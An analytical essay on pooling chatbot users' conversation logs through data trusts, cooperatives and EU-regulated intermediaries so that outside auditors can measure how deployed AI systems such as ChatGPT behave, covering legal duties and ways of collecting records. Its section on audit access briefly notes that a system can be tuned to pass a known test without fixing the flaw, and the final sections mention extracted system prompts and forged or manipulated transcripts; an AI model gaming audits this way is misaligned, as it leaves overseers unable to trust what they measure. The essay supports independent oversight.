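# Data trusts and data cooperatives as a source of evidence for auditing deployed AI systems

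## What outside auditors need and what users hold

Data trusts and data cooperatives pool people's data, or their legal rights over it, and manage the pool on those people's behalf. Both are data intermediaries, bodies that stand between people and the organisations that hold or want their data. They could supply evidence about AI systems already in public use. Members would hand over their conversations with a chatbot and their complaints about it, and outside auditors would use the collection to check how the chatbot behaves. Whether this could work depends first on what the auditors need and how much of it ordinary users have.

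### External audits

In an external audit, people independent of the provider (the company that runs an AI system) assess the system against a stated question or standard. The standard might be a law or the provider's own safety policy. The question might be as narrow as whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verifying whether a particular claim by the provider is true from evaluating how its systems and practices measure up to a standard, and treats both as part of an audit.

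Auditors can be more or less independent of the company they audit. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) distinguishes third-party audits from those done by a company's own staff or by auditors it has contracted. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, sets a looser standard, under which the largest services choose and hire their own yearly auditors, subject to rules against conflicts of interest. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) still classes these audits as external. It also describes how regulators can approve "vetted researchers" under the same law to obtain data from a platform. An auditor working from a pool of user data might have neither a contract with the platform nor a regulator's approval.

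Before a model is released, developers, and sometimes government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, try to provoke dangerous behaviour so that they can fix it. Brundage and colleagues credit this testing with catching real problems. But once the model is part of a product, the provider adds instructions and filters, keeps adjusting them, and switches to new versions of the model, while users ask questions that no tester thought of. Brundage and colleagues also say that an audit's conclusions can become outdated within days or weeks. An audit of a deployed system therefore has to examine the product as people use it, probably more than once.

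### Three levels of access

How much an auditor can conclude depends on audit access, meaning the data, systems and documents they can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access to the system into black-box (send inputs, read outputs), grey-box (see some of the inner workings) and white-box (see all of them, and retrain the model). It also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and details of deployment. For pooled user data, a coarser division works better: querying the system from outside, reading records of its real use, and inspecting its internals along with the company's documents.

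An auditor can query a deployed AI system with little more than an account. In a structured test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, under-triaged 52% of emergency cases, meaning it treated them as less urgent than they were. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) rightly cites this result as direct evidence of failure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and the queries are easy to repeat. But the auditor writes the questions, and Casper and colleagues warn that the choice of inputs biases the results. They also warn that a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. And because clinicians wrote the cases in the ChatGPT Health test, the 52% rate doesn't estimate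 how often people with real emergencies get bad advice.

Records of real use let auditors examine answers to questions that people actually asked. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete histories. These contained 202,590 conversations, of which 15,555 concerned health. Another company's AI model scored the answers for safety and rated roughly one health conversation in five as high-risk. When the model was also given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. These figures do not count injuries or estimate the risk for all users, because the scores did not come from a clinician and the participants were crowdworkers who volunteered for pay.

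Inspection gives auditors the most access, and it generally requires the provider's cooperation or a law that compels it. For audits under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) entitles auditors to data (including personal data), algorithmic systems, testing environments, internal documents, staff and premises. It also calls for "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that the audit has missed no misstatement. These rules have only just begun to extend to chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*,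 note that the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million EU users, and that it remains open whether the chat function will be designated separately. They think there is a case that the rules cover the chat function anyway, as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Until this is settled, it is unclear whether a mandatory audit would cover an answer about medication that involved no web search.

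Cost also limits access. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one drawing on extensive internal documents and staff interviews costs $1 million or more.

### Who holds the records

Auditors may be able to learn whether a chatbot can give dangerous advice by querying it, but to measure how often it does, they need to know how many relevant conversations took place, which only records of use can show. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, gives an example from elections. After researchers found that leading chatbots were giving wrong information about US voting, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions at all. Nicholas argues that nobody could tell whether the misinformation this prevented outweighed the useful answers it blocked without data on how many people were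 asking Gemini about elections and what they were asking.

The provider holds the full set of records. Social media posts are often public, but people use chatbots in private, and companies are reluctant to share what they collect for reasons of privacy, security, reputation and competition. A company can learn a lot from its own records. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Anthropic's Societal Impacts team ran an automated tool over 249,834 conversations drawn at random from consumer traffic on Claude.ai. The tool classified them on 17 dimensions, including the stakes of the task and where friction occurred, and each conversation was labeled with the model version that had served it. An outsider cannot draw such a random sample without access to the complete set of conversations.

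The public gets only what companies decide to publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a project that combines existing collections of conversations gathered with users' consent. Data that a company agrees to share may still be inadequate for an audit. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two prediction models, one for reoffending and one for healthcare coverage, and found that trimming and anonymising individual records could sharply increase the error in even a simple comparison between demographic groups.

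Chat records do have one unusual property, though. Each conversation has at least two parties, and the user often has a copy.

### One exchange, two logs

A user-side log is a record of an interaction that the user can see, export or capture. A provider-side log is the provider's own record of the interaction, including fields the user never sees.

In an invented case, a woman asks a chatbot about her diet in March and mentions that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. In May she hurts her knee, opens a new conversation and asks how much ibuprofen she can take. The chatbot gives the usual adult dose without warning her that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

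A user sees only her question and the answer. Between the two, the provider's software may put a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) before her message, add stored notes about her from earlier conversations, pick one of several models to reply, and filter both her question and the draft answer. The provider can record every one of these steps.

| | User-side log | Provider-side log |
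|---|---|---|
| The question, the answer and the time | Yes | Yes |
| The March conversation about warfarin | Yes, if she exports her whole history | Yes, for as long as the provider keeps it |
| Which model replied | Often a model name | The exact version, and why the software chose it |
| System prompt and settings | Usually missing | Yes |
| Filter results and policy flags | Only a visible refusal or warning | Yes |
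| Similar questions from other users | No | Yes |
| Whether she took the tablets, and what happened next | No, though she knows | No, unless she mentions it |

Existing collections support the user's column. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States, which contain the users' messages, the AI's responses and timestamps. OpenAI's export function also supplies model metadata, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used to compare one generation of ChatGPT with the next. Settings are less well covered. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) studied donated transcripts from companion chatbots, including Character.AI, where users create the personas they talk to. The transcripts did not include the personas' settings, so the paper's Character.AI results are averages over many different characters.

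A body that relays messages between users and the provider can record somewhat more. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses WildChat, a public dataset whose makers gave people free chatbot access in exchange for permission to record their conversations. WildChat includes the model used, the time, the user's country, a hashed IP address and the result of a moderation check, but it doesn't show what happened inside the provider's systems.

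The last row of the table covers what a person did with an answer, which neither log records. The user knows more about this than the provider does and can document it in a complaint.

### The proposal

Some users already donate their logs. Data donation means voluntarily giving one's own records to researchers or to a pool. In the study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, participants downloaded their histories with OpenAI's export tool, and a script on their own machines removed names and email addresses before any data left those machines. But donation alone does not create a lasting organization accountable to the donors.

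In a data trust, trustees hold people's data, or rights over it, and must use them for those people's benefit or for the trust's stated purpose. A data cooperative is an organisation that pools its members' data. The members own and govern it, and can change its direction by voting.

Data trusts and data cooperatives both rely on fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally for another person and avoid conflicts with that person's interests. For example, a trustee managing a child's inheritance may not lend the money to his own business, even on good terms. The law binds trusts and cooperatives differently, but the hope in both cases is that whoever manages the pooled data will put the members first.

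Under the proposal, chatbot users would join a trust or cooperative and contribute their user-side logs, their complaints, and perhaps the authority to make access requests for them (an access request is a legal demand for the personal data an organisation holds about someone). The steward, meaning the trustees, board or staff who run the pool, would keep this material under a duty of loyalty and let external auditors analyse it for purposes the members had accepted. The main attraction is that auditors could read records of real use instead of querying the chatbot. They wouldn't need the provider's consent, and they could return to the pool each month as the product changed. The obvious objection is that people who join are unlikely to resemble people who do not. A provider that disliked an auditor's findings could raise this objection, and only the provider would hold the data to prove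 it.

### A running example

A hypothetical pool has 20,000 chatbot users who each have 100 conversations a month. Its steward wants to help an auditor find out how often the chatbot gives dangerous health advice. The figure of 100 a month is a high assumption, because the donors in the four-country study averaged about 160 conversations each over their entire histories, some of which went back to late 2022.

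The pool would take in two million conversations a month, roughly ten times as many as that whole study. If about one in thirteen concerned health, as among the donors, the auditor would have some 150,000 health conversations to assess each month, far too many for doctors to read. If one in five of those were rated high-risk, there would be 30,000 high-risk conversations a month. Both proportions come from a different group of people and may not apply to this pool.

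"How often" also needs a definition. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a high-risk answer in about a fifth of health conversations, yet in every country more than half of the users had received at least one. A regulator assessing the assistant might reasonably care about either number. The auditor must also decide how much of a member's history to consider when judging an answer. Someone who read only the May conversation about the sore knee would probably mark the ibuprofen advice as safe.

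## Legal forms and the duties they impose

If chatbot users give their conversations to a steward who sells them or ignores the users' wishes, their legal options depend on the legal form of the arrangement. The form also affects whether the steward may use the pooled conversations for an audit that mostly helps other people.

### Trusts

In the fourteenth century, some English landowners transferred the title to their land before going on crusade and could not get it back when they came home. The common-law courts offered them no remedy, but the court of equity treated the person with the title as a trustee, who had to manage the land for someone else's benefit. Lawyers call the person who sets up a trust its settlor and the person it serves its beneficiary.

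*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes using the same device for personal data. Members would be both settlors and beneficiaries, and would pool their rights under data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR entitles people to obtain a copy of their data, to move some of it to another service and, in certain cases, to make a company erase it. Independent trustees would exercise these rights for all members and negotiate with companies over how they use the data, with the threat of erasure as one source of bargaining power. Someone joining a social network would no longer need to study its terms. She would name her trust, and the company would apply whatever it had agreed with her trustees.

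Although a contract could achieve much of this, Delacroix and Lawrence prefer a trust because of the duties it imposes. Someone with an ordinary duty of care has to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A trustee must also be loyal, and may draw a fee but not otherwise profit from the position. If members sue, the trustees must show that they promoted the members' interests prudently, impartially and openly. A court can also supervise the trustees and step in to enforce the trust.

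Suppose a steward licensed the pool's health conversations to a marketing firm in which she owned shares. Members suing under a contract would have to identify the clause she had broken and probably show what they had lost. If she were a trustee, owning the shares would be enough to put her in breach, even if the firm paid a fair price, unless the members or the trust's terms had allowed it.

The trustees need not store the conversations. Members could keep them on their own devices, or another trust with better engineers could store them. The trustees would still decide who may use them and on what terms. Delacroix and Lawrence also want many trusts with different terms. Some would open data to research, while others would seek money or keep risks low, and people could switch if they disagreed with their own trust.

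### What a trustee would hold

A trustee has to hold property, and lawyers disagree about whether data counts as property. In 2019 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, commissioned a report from the legal academic Chris Reed and two law firms. They concluded that "data is not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense" and proposed contracts or companies instead. English case law partly supports them. In 1978 a court held that the confidential information in an exam paper was not intangible property. In a 2014 case about a database of subscribers, an appeal judge wrote that the law treats the physical medium and any rights that the information creates as property, but has never treated the information itself as property.

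Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trustees hold rights, not things. A trustee of land holds a right to the land, and a trustee of a bank account holds a right to demand payment from the bank. Trustees also routinely hold copyrights in songs, even though anyone can copy a song and it is hard to exclude people from it. The trustees of a data trust would likewise hold the members' rights under the GDPR, so nobody would have to settle whether data is property. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that some rights, such as the right to vote or a licence to practise dentistry, are too personal to be held in trust, but they see no obvious reason of public policy to treat data rights the same way.

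That reply deals with property, but the trustees still have to acquire the rights. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that, on their reading, the GDPR does not let people mandate a third party to exercise their rights of access, portability and erasure. Article 80 lets a person authorise a non-profit to lodge complaints and go to court for her, but it does not cover those three rights. They want legislation to fill the gap, and argue that national laws could probably do so without breaching EU law because companies' duties would not increase. They add that the contracts and companies recommended in the Open Data Institute's report would face the same difficulty.

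Delacroix and Lawrence quote a textbook that cites a dispute between the boxing promoters Don King and Frank Warren, in which an English court upheld a trust of contracts that could not be transferred. The case helps data trusts less than it might seem to, because Warren already held the contracts and could become their trustee without a transfer. In a data trust, the member holds the right and someone else is the trustee, so the right would have to be transferred. Delacroix and Lawrence seem right that the property question is a distraction, and the transfer of rights looks like the real obstacle.

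This obstacle is smaller for conversations that members have already exported. A member can license her copy to the trustees by contract, and trustees can hold contractual rights. A trust that pooled only user-side logs could therefore probably start without new legislation, but one that planned to make access requests in its own name would have a weaker legal basis.

### Data trusts without trustees

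Some "data trusts" are not legal trusts. In a 2017 review of AI for the British government, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti used the name for a repeatable framework of terms and mechanisms through which organisations that hold data could share it with those that want to build AI. Delacroix and Lawrence think such frameworks are useful but can't see what, if anything, they have in common with legal trusts. The people the data describes need not be parties to these frameworks.

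Calling an arrangement a "trust" can also reassure people more than it should. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a "civic data trust" after critics attacked its plans for collecting data in a new district of Toronto. Van der Sloot and Keymolen, in *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?* (2022), recall the fear that Google would influence who sat on the board, and ask what a trust would then have added. If a chatbot provider set up something similar for its own logs, it would still choose what to share, and its users might have no trustee to sue.

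### Loyalty from the company itself

The American constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies such as Google and Facebook as "information fiduciaries", which may not use people's data against them, instead of setting up a separate body. He reasons that people depend on these companies and have little idea what the companies do with their data, which puts people in roughly the position of a patient with a doctor. Governments would offer tax breaks or other economic incentives to companies that accepted the role. Van der Sloot and Keymolen quote another lawyer's list of what would count as a breach: using data to manipulate people or discriminate against them, sharing it without consent, or violating the company's own privacy policy.

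Balkin wants to keep the duties fairly narrow, because a company under a very broad duty might be unable to make any money from the data. Delacroix and Lawrence think this concern reveals a conflict of interest, because the directors of a data company have to maximise the value of the data for shareholders and cannot also be loyal to the people it came from. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. Van der Sloot and Keymolen report a related point from the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, which is that lawyers and doctors use information to do a job for the client, whereas internet companies are in the business of processing the data.

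Balkin can fairly reply that fiduciaries are allowed to earn a living, and Delacroix and Lawrence agree. How far a company's interests conflict with its users' depends on how it makes money. A chatbot company that lives on subscriptions has less reason to exploit its users' conversations than one that sells advertising. Audits, however, create a direct conflict under either business model, because the company would have to decide, as its users' loyal agent, whether to give their conversations to someone who might publish its failures. Balkin's narrow duties would not oblige it to do so. They might make a provider behave better, but they would not create a pool of data or give an auditor access to one.

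### Cooperatives

Each member of a cooperative usually has one vote, however much they contribute, and the members elect the board and approve the rules. In 2019 Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland of MIT proposed data cooperatives modelled on credit unions, which are member-owned banks. A credit union already keeps sensitive records about its members and has duties to them. Hardjono and Pentland suggested that it could also manage and analyse their other data, and use what it learned to negotiate better services and discounts. Outsiders would submit an algorithm for approval, and the cooperative would run it on its own machines and give them the answer but no copy of the data.

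An auditor could count many things this way. For example, she could submit a classifier and get back the share of health conversations it rated high-risk. But a doctor would have to read at least a sample of the conversations to check whether the classifier's ratings were right.

The comparison with banking has limits. Deposits are interchangeable, so a credit union can lend out a member's money without revealing anything about her, whereas a conversation about warfarin and a sore knee describes a particular person. Deposit insurance can usually repay members if a credit union fails, but nothing can make a leaked conversation private again.

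Voting also has weaknesses. If 600 of the pool's 20,000 members voted in an annual ballot, 301 could decide what happened to everyone's conversations. A majority might also approve something one member finds intolerable, such as selling access to an insurer. She would then have to rely on data protection law, because a cooperative's directors usually owe loyalty to the cooperative rather than to each member individually.

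The table compares the powers people would typically have under each form in a common-law country. Details vary with local law and each body's terms.

| | Trust | Cooperative | Information fiduciary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue over disloyalty | Any member, as a beneficiary | Usually the cooperative; members can sometimes sue on its behalf | Users, if the law that creates the duty lets them |
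| Who can remove the steward | A court, or whoever the terms name | The members, by vote | Shareholders |
| What members decide | Which trust to join, and anything the terms leave to them | Who sits on the board, the rules and broad policy | Whether to use the service |

A trust is more useful than a cooperative to one aggrieved member, who can sue without persuading anybody else. If many members are dissatisfied, a cooperative serves them better because they can vote out the board without hiring a lawyer. Few people are likely to go to court over a pool of chat logs, so the vote may be more useful in practice. A lawsuit also compensates no one if the trustees have no money. Delacroix and Lawrence raise this problem and ask whether trustees should carry liability insurance and who would pay for it.

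Founders can combine the powers of a trust and a cooperative by writing trust terms that require the trustees to consult the members continuously. Delacroix and Lawrence say that such a trust would work much like a cooperative, with the addition of fiduciary duties.

### Doubts about relying on trust

Van der Sloot and Keymolen accept that an independent data trust avoids most of the conflict of interest in Balkin's proposal, but they are not sure that anyone should want one. In their account, trusting someone means depending on conduct you can't control while expecting it to turn out well. Most members of the pool could not check what a steward did with two million conversations a month. Certification by another independent body would help, but members would have to trust the certifier too.

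Their most serious worry is that data trusts may lead to more processing of personal data. Balkin's duties restrict what companies do with data they already have. A data trust collects data so that others can use it, and people who would never give their records to a large technology company might give them to a trust that deals with one. Companies therefore have reason to promote the trusts they like and to get their own people onto the boards. A chatbot provider that expects a critical audit would have a similar reason to want a sympathetic trustee.

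They also doubt that a trust can represent a very mixed membership. People with the same disease may want much the same things from a medical trust. Chatbot users have less in common, and trustees could not negotiate separate terms for each of 20,000 people. The trustees would have to sort members into a few profiles, and some members would fit none of them.

Van der Sloot and Keymolen find nothing in the GDPR that forbids data trusts, so long as members give sufficiently specific consent. They also find no legal framework designed for such trusts, and they leave basic questions open. Could Google found a data trust, or could a Russian company found one that collects political preferences before an election? May a trust charge for access, and if so, who keeps the money? Should members sit on the committee that decides which outsiders get access?

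A founder could settle many of these questions in the trust's terms, for example by barring the provider's employees from the board and requiring the trust to publish every access request. The worry about more processing is harder to address, because an audit pool exists to let outsiders examine conversations they would otherwise never see. The members have to decide whether the audits are worth the extra processing.

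### The EU's categories

The EU has tried to supply a framework for data intermediaries in general. Its Data Governance Act has applied since September 2023. Antoine's *The Data Governance Act* describes it as relying heavily on the idea of increasing trust. The Act covers data intermediation services, which connect people or companies that have data with others who want to use it. *Data intermediation services providers*, by the Czech regulator CTU, lists three types: services for companies that hold data, services for individuals, and data cooperatives. Under the Act, a cooperative consists of individuals, sole traders or small firms, and its main aims are to help them exercise their data rights and to negotiate terms on their behalf. The Act describes those rights as personal and impossible to waive, which fits badly with a trust that takes them over completely.

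Separate rules apply to data altruism organisations, which collect data that people give voluntarily for objectives of general interest, such as medical research. Donors may recover their costs but receive no other reward.

Intermediaries have to be neutral. According to the European Commission, they must keep the intermediation service legally separate from any other services they provide, and may not make its price depend on whether a customer uses those other services. They may use the data they acquire only to improve the intermediation service. These rules stop an intermediary from exploiting its customers' data or pushing them towards its other products, which makes sense for a marketplace. But a trustee is supposed to take the members' side, and neutrality doesn't require that. The Act goes some way towards requiring loyalty, since an intermediary that helps individuals exercise their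 rights must act in those individuals' best interest.

A provider must notify a national authority before it starts, but does not have to wait for a decision, according to a recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. The authorities then handle complaints. In Austria, the authority investigates intermediaries and altruism organisations when any person or company complains, according to USP's *Data governance*, a page on the government's business portal. Complaining to a regulator is much cheaper than suing a trustee, and the regulator then runs the case instead of the member.

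By November 2025, only 27 intermediation providers had registered across the EU, where the Commission had expected 100 to 150. This was partly because several governments had still not named an authority. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, took over enforcement in November 2024. ACM's *Data Governance Act* announces the first Dutch registration and calls on other organisations to follow. Providers also complained about the rules, particularly the cost of running a separate legal entity.

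### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of its rules into the Data Act. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also limit access requests. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Act's compulsory regime created unnecessary costs in a young market and made it hard for intermediaries to fund themselves sustainably.

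Under that draft, registration would be voluntary. Registered providers could call themselves "recognised in the Union" and display a common logo, while unregistered providers could still operate under the GDPR and ordinary law. Functional separation would replace legal separation, so one company could offer both intermediation and other services as long as it kept them organisationally separate. Small firms would be exempt from this requirement too, and a steward with a few dozen staff would probably qualify as one.

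Registered providers would still have to act in individuals' best interest when helping them exercise their rights. They could use the data only to make it available to data users. Analysing it would count as an extra service, which a larger provider could offer only if a member or data user explicitly asked. So a registered steward could give an auditor access to the pool fairly easily, but might need a request before running its own audit.

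Anyone could ask the national authority to check a registered body. The authority could order the body to correct a breach, and if it still did not comply, it would lose its label and its place on the register. These sanctions have force only if the label is worth something. Members of a steward that never registered would have to rely on the GDPR, their contract or trust law. Registration would not exempt a steward from any of these, because under the draft the new rules create no legal basis for processing personal data.

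The draft has one register for intermediation providers and another for altruism organisations. Its articles on registration do not mention cooperatives, which would have to qualify as one or the other.

None of this is law yet. The clauses described here come from the June draft, and the negotiating position that the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) may differ from it. Talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Parliament probably won't have one until February 2027, and every line could still change (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Two of its committees have already written new rules on data intermediation into a joint draft report (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers'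 Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Until the institutions agree, the Data Governance Act applies, including compulsory notification and legal separation.

### An audit that mostly helps other people

The steward of the 20,000-member pool has to decide whether to support the audit of the chatbot's health advice. If the chatbot had as many users as ChatGPT's search function has in the EU, about one in 8,000 users would be a member. The members would supply the conversations and bear the risk of a leak, but nearly all the benefit of safer advice would go to people outside the pool.

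A trustee whose terms mention only the members' benefit would take a legal risk by supporting the audit. The members use the chatbot, so they would gain something from the audit, and a court might accept that. But English courts have been strict with trustees who pursue wider causes. In *Cowan v Scargill*, in the 1980s, trustees nominated by the mineworkers' union refused to approve a pension fund's investment plan unless it excluded foreign investments and industries that competed with coal. The judge ruled that the trustees had to put the beneficiaries' interests first, which for a pension fund normally meant their financial interests. A steward who turned away a paying customer to make room for an unpaid audit could face the same argument.

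Better terms would remove most of this risk. Delacroix and Lawrence expect some trusts to favour the public good, and they note that trustees can hold rights for a legally enforceable purpose as well as for particular people. If the terms named public audits of AI systems as an aim, a steward who supported one would be carrying out the trust. It would be wise to keep the members as beneficiaries alongside that aim, because in England a trust that has only a purpose must generally be charitable, and public authorities then have the main role in enforcing it. Members would lose much of the power to sue that made a trust attractive.

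The board of a cooperative could put the audit to a members' vote. A clear majority would give the board strong authority to go ahead, but a later vote could stop the audit halfway through a year of monthly measurements. British law also recognises the community benefit society, whose members vote much as they would in a cooperative but which must be run for the community's benefit. That would suit this pool better than a cooperative set up only to serve its members.

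An EU intermediation provider could give the auditor access with the members' consent, but it would be an awkward choice. The June draft would require fair and non-discriminatory procedures for data users, so a provider that wanted to admit safety auditors and exclude advertisers would have to justify the difference by what its members had agreed to. If the auditor paid nothing, the arrangement might fall outside the definition, because the draft covers only services that aim to establish "relationships of an economic character".

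The data altruism organisation comes closest to what the steward needs. It exists to serve the general interest, so it does not have to show that its members gained more than anyone else. Under the June draft it would have to be a non-profit legal person, independent of any for-profit entity. A common-law trust is not a legal person, so its trustees would need to incorporate, but a non-profit cooperative might already qualify. National law partly determines which objectives count as being in the general interest. The draft's examples include healthcare and scientific research but not AI auditing, though a study of dangerous health advice could plausibly count as either healthcare or scientific research.

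In the EU, the steward's best option is probably a non-profit cooperative or foundation that names public auditing as a purpose in its statutes and registers as a data altruism organisation. Where trust law is available, a trust with the same purpose in its terms could also work, and would give each member a stronger claim in court. Either arrangement limits what the steward can do. For example, a data altruism organisation short of money could not start selling its members' conversations to advertisers, even if most members voted for it.

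## Getting user records into a pool

Whatever its legal form, a new pool starts empty, and its members' conversations are stored on the provider's servers. A steward can get copies through account exports, access requests, portability requests, a browser extension, public share links, or a gateway (a separate free chatbot service that records what people type into it). Few of these routes supply everything an auditor would need in the warfarin case: the conversations from both March and May, some sign that the same person wrote both, and some assurance that nobody had edited them.

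### Account exports

A ChatGPT user can export her history by requesting it in the settings menu, waiting for an emailed link and downloading a compressed folder. She can then upload the folder to the pool's website. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the histories of 300 people in much the same way. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Their collection, InVivoGPT, contains 138,000 conversations, or about 460 per person, dating from December 2022 to January 2026.

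The folder contains the user's conversations, with message identifiers, times and model names. It also lists the answers she rated and the conversations she shared, and holds copies of documents and images that she uploaded or ChatGPT generated. Karnam and colleagues made only the conversations compulsory, and did not collect the file with the user's name, phone number and email address. A steward would want the ratings too, because a thumbs-down shows which answer a user disliked.

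Exports can also contain details missing from the answer on screen. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to gather 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In about 48,700 exchanges the chatbot had searched the web, and the records included the queries it sent, the results it received and the pages it cited. By comparing the answers with the results, the researchers found that some claims came from pages the chatbot had read but not cited. If the ibuprofen answer had drawn on a web page, an auditor could check whether that page warned about blood thinners.

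System prompts are still missing from user records, so Amani and colleagues had to use versions that others had extracted from OpenAI's models and published. They gave one model, o4-mini, the search instructions written for another, GPT-5.3-chat, and sent it 1,000 user questions. It searched the web for 478 of them, compared with 634 under its own instructions. An auditor who saw a drop like that in the pool's exports, with no change in the model's name, could not tell whether the provider had updated the model or rewritten its instructions.

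Forgery is easy because an exported conversation is an ordinary text file. A member could rewrite an answer before uploading it, and nothing in the fields that Karnam and colleagues list would reveal the change. The provider could check the message identifiers against its own records, but an auditor could not. A few forgeries would barely change a rate calculated from 150,000 health conversations, but one could discredit a report based on a single shocking example.

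The provider controls the export tool and can make it less useful without removing it, for instance by leaving out search results or changing the file format so that the pool's software fails. Exports also usually lack chats that members have deleted.

Many people have no usable way to export their conversations. On some business plans, only an administrator can retrieve staff conversations. Under the GDPR, the employer is usually the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and the AI company processes it on the employer's behalf. An employee would then have to send her access request to her employer, who may not want an outside auditor reading office chats. Someone who uses a chatbot on a pharmacy's website may also have no account with the company that built the model. A pool that relied on exports would cover personal accounts fairly well but workplace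 use badly.

### Access and portability requests

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them and to information about how the company uses it. They can request both by letter or form. The company may check the requester's identity and normally has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. The requester can then pass the reply to the pool.

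In principle, this right covers all the personal data the company holds about her, not only what an export button provides. For a chatbot user, that might include safety flags on her messages or notes the system has stored about her. René Mahieu, in Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025), recalls that Facebook repeatedly refused to give the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems all of his data, arguing that its download tool already provided everything relevant. The Austrian Supreme Court rejected that argument. It would probably also fail for a chatbot company that relied on its export button.

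InVivoGPT doesn't test how much more data users could get by pressing for it. Karnam and colleagues describe their participants as exercising their rights under Article 15 of the GDPR, but the files look like OpenAI's standard export, and about half of the participants were in the United States, where people generally can't rely on the GDPR. Users probably couldn't get some fields even if they pressed. A system prompt that is identical for every user is hard to describe as one person's data, and a company can withhold material to protect trade secrets or other people's rights.

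Under the Article 20 right to portability, a user can ask for her data in a machine-readable format, or have the company send it directly to another organisation if that is technically feasible. Direct transfer would suit a pool because the member would never handle the file and could not edit it. But the right covers only data that she "provided", and only if the company processes it on the basis of her consent or a contract. Her question about ibuprofen clearly counts as data she provided. The company could argue that the answer does not, because its model generated it, and an auditor can do little with questions alone.

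A company can obstruct both kinds of request by stalling, demanding more proof of identity, or sending an incomplete reply. According to the Verfassungsblog article, non-compliance and weak enforcement already keep the right of access from working as it should.

### Browser extensions

A member can install a browser extension that copies each conversation as it appears on the page. The steward receives the text and any warning or refusal that the interface displayed, even if the member later deletes the chat. Because the steward writes the extension, the extension can timestamp and seal each copy immediately. A skilled member could still alter the page before the extension copied it, but that takes more effort than editing a text file.

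*Beyond Red Teaming*, from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics, explains the drawbacks of such a program. It takes money and skill to build, and capturing what people do on phones is nearly impossible, especially on iPhones. If someone checked a dose on her phone in a pharmacy, the pool would have no record of it. A provider can also break the program by redesigning its website, or threaten to sue. NYU researchers who collected data on Facebook received legal threats, even though the participants had agreed to install their tool.

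The Center would rather have AI companies build donation tools themselves. It argues that the companies would benefit, because research on ordinary use would balance the public attention given to failures that testers deliberately provoke. That might persuade a company to help academics, but a company has less to gain from helping a pool whose stated purpose is to look for dangerous advice.

### Public share links

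Most chatbots let users share a conversation through a link that anyone can open. Members could send these links to the steward. So far, researchers have worked with links that people had already made public. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for addresses matching the format of shared links, opened each page in an automated browser and removed personal details. They collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. A second collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), adds links from code repositories, forums and social media. By September 2026 it contained 244,484 conversations from nine services, and its maintainers update it weekly.

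The available fields depend on the service. Yan and colleagues could recover the time of each message from ChatGPT and Grok pages, and the sources behind an answer from Perplexity and Grok pages. Claude's pages showed the model's reasoning but not which version of the model had replied, so an auditor could not use them to compare two versions of Claude.

Share links offer the best protection against forgery. The provider hosts the page, so an auditor can open it and confirm that the text comes from the provider's server. A steward could check exports by asking a random sample of members to create links for particular conversations and delete the links afterwards. However, ChatGPT's shared pages leave out a user's custom instructions, so someone could use those instructions to tell the chatbot to be reckless and then present the result as its normal behaviour.

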